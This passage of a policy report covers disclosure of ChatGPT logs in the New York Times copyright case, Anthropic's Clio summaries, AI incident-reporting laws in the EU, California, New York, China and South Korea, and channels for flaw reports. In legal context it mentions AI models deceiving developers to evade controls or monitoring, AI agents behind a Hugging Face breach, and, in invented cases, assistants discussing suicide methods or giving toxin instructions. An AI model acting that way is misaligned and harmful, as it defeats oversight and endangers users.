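By then the dispute had moved on to which conversations the publishers could read. They had asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI cited the engineering costs and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample, and in November 2025 Wang ordered it to do so. She found that OpenAI had not explained how this would put users' privacy at risk despite the court's protective order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). In December she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt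 Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), his ruling relied on three protections: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the protective order restricted who could see what remained. Stein said Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

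OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. The court wanted the unrelated ones too, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its copying was *fair use*, a legal exception to copyright. Lee (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that OpenAI probably expected to control what the logs would reveal. As a result, lawyers in a case about newspaper articles could receive a user's conversation about a divorce or an illness, though without the user's name.

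OpenAI's first version, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. The order, as quoted by the AI lawsuit website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required these logs to be de-identified first as well.

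In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They also say it replaced more than a million conversations in the chosen sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

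OpenAI is now using the sample in its defence. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. That rate depends on which conversations were sampled. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. The publishers argue that the replacements also left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main questions without a trial.

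### Who can obtain a log, and how

Users have the easiest access, since they can usually read and export their own chats. In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR also gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. The GDPR does not cover users who have died, so their relatives depend on national law, a lawsuit or access to the user's phone.

A provider's staff can read conversations without a court order if the company's own rules permit it. Google tells users that trained reviewers, some from outside companies, read a subset of chats. It warns users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read conversations in the business data it now keeps for 30 days. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in some cases, such as when it is automatically flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each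 time they do.

Police in the United States generally need a search warrant to obtain the text of stored conversations, while a subpoena is often enough for basic account details. Police in other countries usually have to send a request through their own government, which can take months. Even with a warrant, police cannot obtain text that the provider has already deleted.

People who sue a provider can request logs through *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery can yield many logs, but it can take a long time. In the New York Times case, the publishers first requested output logs in May 2024 and received the first version of the sample 19 months later. A bereaved family would have fewer lawyers, but it would usually need the records of only one or two accounts.

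British Columbia's government asked OpenAI for a mass shooter's chat history without a court order and did not get it. The attacker had used ChatGPT before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, and OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the records. Sharma did not explain the refusal and said "we should all be asking them why". OpenAI declined an interview and sent CTV News a statement that expressed sympathy and promised cooperation with governments and police, but also gave no reason.

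A company can have good reason to refuse an informal request like this, because a provider that gave private chats to any government that asked would endanger its users. That reason is much weaker once a court can examine the request and limit who sees the chats. British Columbia has now sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco, so it may be able to seek the records through discovery. OpenAI holds the record that would show what ChatGPT told the attacker, but it has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

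Regulators have stronger powers than other outsiders, but those powers depend on what they are investigating. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority can demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider with a reasoned request. European privacy regulators can demand any personal data they need for an investigation, whatever the system's risk class, but they enforce privacy law. An authority that wants to know whether an ordinary chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may have to rely on consumer or product safety law.

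Outside researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to share, though some have collected conversations themselves. WildChat, a public dataset, contains chats from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. But people who know that researchers will publish their chats may well avoid the subjects that matter most for safety.

### Can summaries replace the logs?

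Anthropic's Clio system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), lets staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

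The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also ran it on a million real conversations with Claude. In one safety investigation, Clio revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have missed the network.

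Summaries can therefore be better than raw logs for questions about large numbers of conversations. A regulator could use summaries to see whether more people are asking a chatbot about medicines, or whether a new kind of fraud is spreading. Anthropic's researchers also compared Clio's results with those of their safety classifiers and found that the classifiers had flagged some harmless conversations and missed some harmful ones. An outside body could run the same comparison without receiving millions of private chats.

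Summaries cannot show what happened in a single case. Clio removes small groups of conversations to protect privacy, so it may discard the rare conversation that ended in a death. Even if that conversation stays in a large group, a label such as "questions about life insurance" would not show that the chatbot failed to mention a helpline. A topic summary also could not have produced OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim copies, because someone has to compare the words of a reply with the article.

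Summaries are also weak evidence about the company that produces them. The provider chooses which conversations to include, what the model looks for and how large a group of conversations must be to be reported. The model that writes the summaries can also make mistakes. An outsider could check them by reading a few hundred original conversations, chosen at random, under confidentiality rules like those in the New York Times case, if the company had not yet deleted the conversations.

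## Which incidents must a provider report by law?

Courts and regulators can ask for a conversation log only if they know something happened. British Columbia's government knew what to ask OpenAI for because the Tumbler Ridge shooting was public. Most harmful conversations never make the news, and outsiders learn about them only if somebody reports them. Several governments now require AI companies to report certain events, but their laws cover very different events.

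The table compares the main duties as of December 2026. California defines a *frontier developer* as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law, linked to a high-risk system | Provider to a national authority, or to the AI Office if one company made both model and system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover where the AI Office enforces; otherwise national law decides | On paper, but no system counts as high-risk before December 2027 |
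| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | The same harms, linked to one of the most capable general-purpose models; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Model provider to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes |
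| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Large developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | No single event; a yearly count of crisis referrals | Operator of a companion chatbot to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | The office publishes the data | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, except the yearly report |
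| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content or illegal use | Service provider to the authorities | No fixed number of days | No reports | Penalties under other laws | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No single event; results of risk management | Developer of the largest models to the science ministry | No deadline for single events | No reports | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order | Yes, with a grace period for fines |
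| United States, federal law | No general duty | | | | | |

### Article 73 has no systems to cover yet

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers a wide range of harms, but no company has to report anything under it in December 2026. The reason is the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that EU lawmakers passed in July, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It left Article 73 unchanged, and *Article 113*, which sets the AI Act's start dates, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date, with no exception for Article 73. But the amendment delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the logging duty, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then no system is legally high-risk, so the reporting duty does not yet apply to any system. The law firm Pinsent Masons simply counts incident reporting among the delayed rules.

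The delay could last much longer for products already on sale. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same design share the exemption. An employer could use a recruitment chatbot released in 2027 for years without its provider having to report any incidents. But chat products change often, and a provider that replaced the underlying model would struggle to argue that the design was the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

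*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a provider to report an incident immediately once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The provider has at most 15 days to report, and less for incidents involving deaths, critical infrastructure or widespread infringements. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. The national authority must inform the Commission immediately, whether or not the authority has acted.

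The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the provider's deadline can start when the deployer finds out, a deployer that is slow to tell the provider could use up most of the time. For example, if an employer learns on 1 March that its recruitment chatbot has been rejecting disabled applicants, and tells the software company on 12 March, the company would have to report by 16 March.

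Under the Commission's draft guidance, serious harm to health includes a life-threatening injury, a condition that requires hospital treatment, and a temporary or permanent impairment of the body. A breach of fundamental-rights law counts only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale, so one biased answer to one applicant would not be enough. An indirect link between the system and the harm can be enough, for example when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because the system misread a scan.

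These definitions come from a draft that the European Commission published on 26 September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, comments were due by 7 November and the final version should apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published. The postponement has made the final version less urgent, but companies now designing their reporting processes have only the draft to work from.

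The Omnibus changed who receives the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a high-risk recruitment product based on its own model, it would report incidents to the AI Office, while a software company that built a similar product on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. Exceptions include products that have their own safety laws and some systems that banks, police and border authorities provide.

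This division also affects the penalties. Article 99 of the AI Act lists infringements that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 73 is not on the list, so national law determines the fine when a company fails to report to a national authority. The AI Office can apply that maximum to any infringement, listed or not. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which could save a conversation that the company would otherwise delete after 30 days.

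### The duty on the most capable models

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude may fall under a different European duty, which already applies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the European duty covers more models.

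Companies have had this duty since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives numbers. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for the first report:

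- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

The company must report the incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model played a part. It must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and the root cause.

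Commitment 9 also requires companies to look for incidents, such as suicides, that they might not otherwise hear about. Few other reporting duties require this. Signatories must consult sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, and make it easy for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems. They must also keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. But if nobody recognises an incident at first, the company may have deleted the conversation by the time a journalist or relative raises it.

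The Code doesn't settle how serious an event has to be to require a report. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to certain harms, while Article 55 covers *models*, which can misbehave in testing long before anyone sells a system based on them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that no deadline obviously applies if a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

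It is also uncertain whether providers must report incidents involving models they have built but not released, since Article 55 applies once a model is on the EU market. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents responsible for the Hugging Face breach in July ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that the company had not released. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes it easier to defend Bastians and Herbosch's view that the incident was reportable. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

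Even a complete report may not reach everyone who could learn from it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different parts of the EU system, and that no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance by the systems it supervises, but not the incident reports.

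### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a *critical safety incident* as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
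- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The term *catastrophic risk* covers only very severe harm. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations would not meet this definition, because no single incident would have harmed more than 50 people.

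A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, so it doesn't require a developer to warn anyone when a user tells a chatbot about plans for a shooting.

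A report under SB 53 need only contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The last item is useful because SB 53, unlike Article 55, clearly covers models that a company uses only in-house. But a developer can meet all four requirements without attaching any logs, so the office would have to request logs to check the description.

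California's public records law does not give anyone access to these reports. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it has reviewed only one or two, readers may learn little more than the number of incidents.

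All frontier developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Such a fine would be negligible for a company with €20 billion in turnover, whereas the European maximum could affect its annual results. The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves another gap, because a developer that trained an equally capable model with fewer operations would not have to report.

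The California and EU laws share some weaknesses. Neither requires companies to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Neither has a mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report, or for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. The inability to combine small incidents is particularly relevant to chat systems, which can give slightly harmful advice to a very large number of people.

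### New York, and a yearly count for companion chatbots

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. This is stricter than European rules for most incidents, but the Code of Practice allows only two days for those involving critical infrastructure. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* therefore overstates the difference when it calls the New York deadline more demanding than anything European developers face at home. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

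New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the law in June 2025. It would have required developers to report a critical failure of their safety controls if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

California's SB 243 deals with ordinary conversations rather than catastrophes. It covers *companion chatbots*, systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, which would include the bank's chatbot in the invented case. It is less clear whether a general assistant counts, because many people use ChatGPT for company even though OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose tool.

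Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year how many of these referrals they made and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the Office of Suicide Prevention publishes the data on its website.

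The referral count is the most public figure that any of these laws will produce, but it leaves out conversations in which the chatbot misses signs of distress and never shows the helpline. A high count could mean that many users are in distress, that the detector is sensitive, or that it reacts to harmless remarks. To tell these apart, the state would need a sample of conversations in which the chatbot made no referral.

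### The United States has no general federal duty

US federal law has no general requirement to report dangerous AI behaviour. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing. Other laws apply only when the event also falls into a category that is already regulated.

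Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information was exposed in a breach, though the types of information protected differ by state. Online services must report to a national clearinghouse any child sexual abuse material they find. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about safety, for example by hiding a known danger. Because the offence is the deception, a company that made no claims about the danger would be harder to pursue.

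A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. If a model's behaviour has harmed nobody, SB 53 requires the developer to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

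### China, South Korea and twenty other jurisdictions

Researchers disagree about which jurisdictions require incident reporting. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* listed China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues listed the EU, California and, from 2027, New York as the only ones with AI-specific mandates. California appears only on the later list because of SB 53. China is missing from that list probably because of differences in what counts as an incident.

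China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a provider finds that a user is using the service for illegal activities, it must restrict or end the service, keep records and report the activity. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed, which makes them broader than the other reporting duties for dangerous requests. But Chinese law also treats some political speech as illegal content, so a provider could have to report a user for criticising the government under the same rule that covers a user who asks for a bomb recipe.

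South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, doesn't require companies to report each safety incident. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can check whether a company has a process. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

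Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies, which a company can ignore without breaking the law.

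They also found that reporting duties mostly use channels from older laws and apply to companies that authorities already supervised for other reasons. If their chatbots failed, a bank might have to tell its financial regulator and a hospital might have to tell a health authority, but the developer of the model behind both chatbots would often not have to report to anyone. Existing channels have experienced staff, but a health authority and a financial regulator are unlikely to notice that they are investigating the same model.

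### Three chat cases

The three cases below are invented. In each, a large company runs a general-purpose assistant on its own model, which meets both the European and the Californian thresholds. In the first, a user dies by suicide after months of conversations in which the assistant discussed methods. In the second, a software fault exposes 200,000 users' chat histories to strangers. In the third, the assistant gives a user detailed instructions for producing a toxin, but the user never acts on them.

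| Law | Suicide | Leaked chats | Unused instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Yes, if the company suspects a link | Possibly | No |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| California, SB 243, from July 2027 | Only as part of a count, if the assistant made referrals | No | No |
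| China | If the replies were illegal content | Under separate cybersecurity rules | Yes, if the provider discovers them |
| South Korea | No report on a single event | Under privacy law | No report on a single event |
| Data breach laws | No | Yes in the EU; in the US it depends on the data | No |

The suicide is most likely to be reported under Article 55. Under the Code, the company would have ten days to report it after learning that its model was involved, provided it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link. The company makes that judgement itself, and it may argue that the user was already ill. Article 73 refers to the member state where an incident occurred, but Article 55 mentions no place, so it is unclear whether the company must report a death in Texas to a European regulator.

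SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and "loss of control" doesn't fit an assistant that was answering its user's questions very well. The family could still sue, but they would have to start with what they knew. If SB 243 covers the assistant, they might argue that the company had no adequate protocol.

The result could be different if the company sold the assistant as a medical device for treating depression. Once Article 73 covers such devices, companies will have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law under it. They must report deaths under the EU's medical device rules instead, which already set a ten-day limit. The same conversation could therefore lead to a mandatory report to a medical regulator or to no report, depending on how the company marketed the product.

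**The leaked chats** involve AI the least of these cases but would be reported to the most authorities. Under the GDPR, the company must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also inform the users if the risk is high, which is likely with intimate conversations. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

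In the United States, whether a provider must report a leak of chats depends on what users typed. State breach laws typically protect items such as Social Security numbers, bank details and, in some states, medical information. A leaked chat containing a user's name and account number could require a notice, while one in which the user confessed to an affair might not. A publicly traded company that considers the leak material to investors must also disclose it within four business days.

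The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might also apply, though perhaps not to a fault in the database that stores chats, which may have nothing to do with the model. Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has also required manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect the security of "products with digital elements". These may include chat apps installed on phones, but are less likely to include services that run only on a website. In China, cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators as little as four hours to report larger incidents.

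If a model gives a user instructions that are never used, only China's measures would clearly require a report, and only if the provider discovered the exchange. The European definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. SB 53 also requires harm unless the model deceived its developer, and this model only answered a question. Under the Code, a company may have to include data on related near misses when it reports a serious incident, but there is no serious incident here.

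Of the three events, this one could have led to the most deaths. The company might have found the exchange through its own classifier, fixed the weakness within a day and told nobody, without breaking the law. Other developers whose models have the same weakness would then have no warning. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public, but its form is for critical safety incidents, and the law does not count this exchange as one.

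## How can users, researchers and employees report a safety problem?

Even if a company lawfully keeps quiet about a chat that contains instructions for making a toxin, the user, a researcher who tried similar prompts or an employee who read the flagged conversation could report the problem. They would use different channels, and only some of these guarantee a reply.

| Channel | Who can use it | Who receives the report | Can it be anonymous? | Does the reporter hear back? |
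|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report form in the product | Any user | Provider | Not on OpenAI's form | Usually up to the provider |
| Security bug bounty | Anyone who finds an eligible flaw | Provider, often through a bounty platform | At Anthropic, but not at Google or OpenAI | Usually |
| Complaint channel required in China | The public | Provider | Not specified | Yes, within a period the provider sets |
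| California's portal | The public and developers | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, but the law doesn't mention anonymity | No duty to reply |
| EU complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI Office | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | AI Office | Yes | Within 7 and 14 working days, then within 3 months (exceptionally 6) |
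| Internal channel under SB 53 | Employees in safety roles at large developers | The company | Yes | Monthly |

### Report forms in the product

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields, at least six of them mandatory. It doesn't accept anonymous reports, and the comparison lists no arrangement for publishing the reports or sharing them with other organisations.

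To reproduce a fault, engineers need to know the model version and which product the user was using. They may also need the user's location, because laws differ. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A button inside the chat could attach these details automatically. With a separate web form, users have to enter them themselves, and those who use a model through another company's product may not know which model it is, just as the daughter in the invented bank case would have known only the bank's name.

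American law mostly lets providers decide whether to answer safety reports. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), frontier developers releasing a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact them, but they don't have to reply.

China's interim measures for generative AI require providers to offer convenient channels for complaints and reports, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome. Users can also complain directly to the authorities. People can use the same channels to report others for political speech that is illegal in China.

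In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires online services to make it easy for users to report illegal content and to take appropriate action on complaints, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* by Ofcom, the communications regulator. But the Act was written mainly for social networks and search engines. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the bot, the bot doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The Act therefore doesn't require providers of such chatbots to give users a way to report illegal content.

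### Bug bounties and researchers' flaw reports

A *bug bounty* is a reward that a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic runs its programme on HackerOne, and OpenAI runs its own on Bugcrowd, where the report form has only seven fields. These programmes come from computer security, and their scope often still reflects that. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and it sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who finds that a chatbot tends to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine might not qualify for any bounty.

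Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting safety problems. Some people instead post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them before the developer fixes the flaw.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the proposal for a better reporting system that they and 32 co-authors made in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argue that a company's own testers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and that outsiders are far more numerous, more independent and bring other expertise. They do not want companies to stop testing in-house, but they believe that researchers now leave many flaws unreported because they fear legal trouble or don't know where to report them.

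A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. If a researcher reports it to one developer and that developer doesn't share the report, other companies' models remain vulnerable. Sharing it would make their users safer, but the developer has little commercial reason to help its competitors.

The proposal has three main parts:

- **A standard flaw report.** It names the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. For harmful replies, it should also state how often they occur. A report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 3 of 200 attempts is much more useful than a single screenshot.
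- **Legal protection for good-faith research.** Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers may need to test a system. Under a *safe harbour*, the company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules.
- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to every affected company and delay publication of sensitive flaws until the companies have had time to fix them.

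Under a safe harbour, a company can promise only that it will not sue. The company cannot make it legal to possess child sexual abuse material, even as evidence that a model produced it. Few of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined warn researchers about this. A coordination centre would be an attractive target for attackers because it would hold reports of unfixed flaws in one place.

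Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. FLARE-AI is a working version of the shared form. Longpre and colleagues built it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and can send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. It does not store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of theft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped develop it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it.

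Progress on the other two parts is less clear. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still called for safe harbours and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. They did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, leaving that to future research.

### Public portals in California and the EU

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. The office has no duty to tell members of the public how it handled their reports, and its yearly summary would leave out any report it had not reviewed.

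The form also includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Users can rarely answer it, and few harmful chats would qualify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lists the triage of incident information (deciding which reports to examine first) among the choices California must still make to implement the law. If the office gives the public's reports low priority, the portal will do little for users.

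The EU has separate tools for the public and for insiders. Any person or organisation can use the complaint form described on the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, but must give a name and contact details. The complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises. If a national authority is responsible, the office may forward the complaint with the complainant's consent.

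The form does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of model providers. For example, a user cannot use it to complain that OpenAI failed to report a death linked to ChatGPT, even though Article 55 may require such a report. A company that builds products on OpenAI's model can use another complaint channel, and an OpenAI employee can use the whistleblower tool.

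The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask questions without learning who the reporter is. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) adds that contractors, shareholders and board members may use the tool as well as employees. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

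When the Commission launched the tool in November 2025, confidentiality was the main safeguard for its users. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected them from retaliation when they report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco would probably still have to rely on confidentiality and American law.

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

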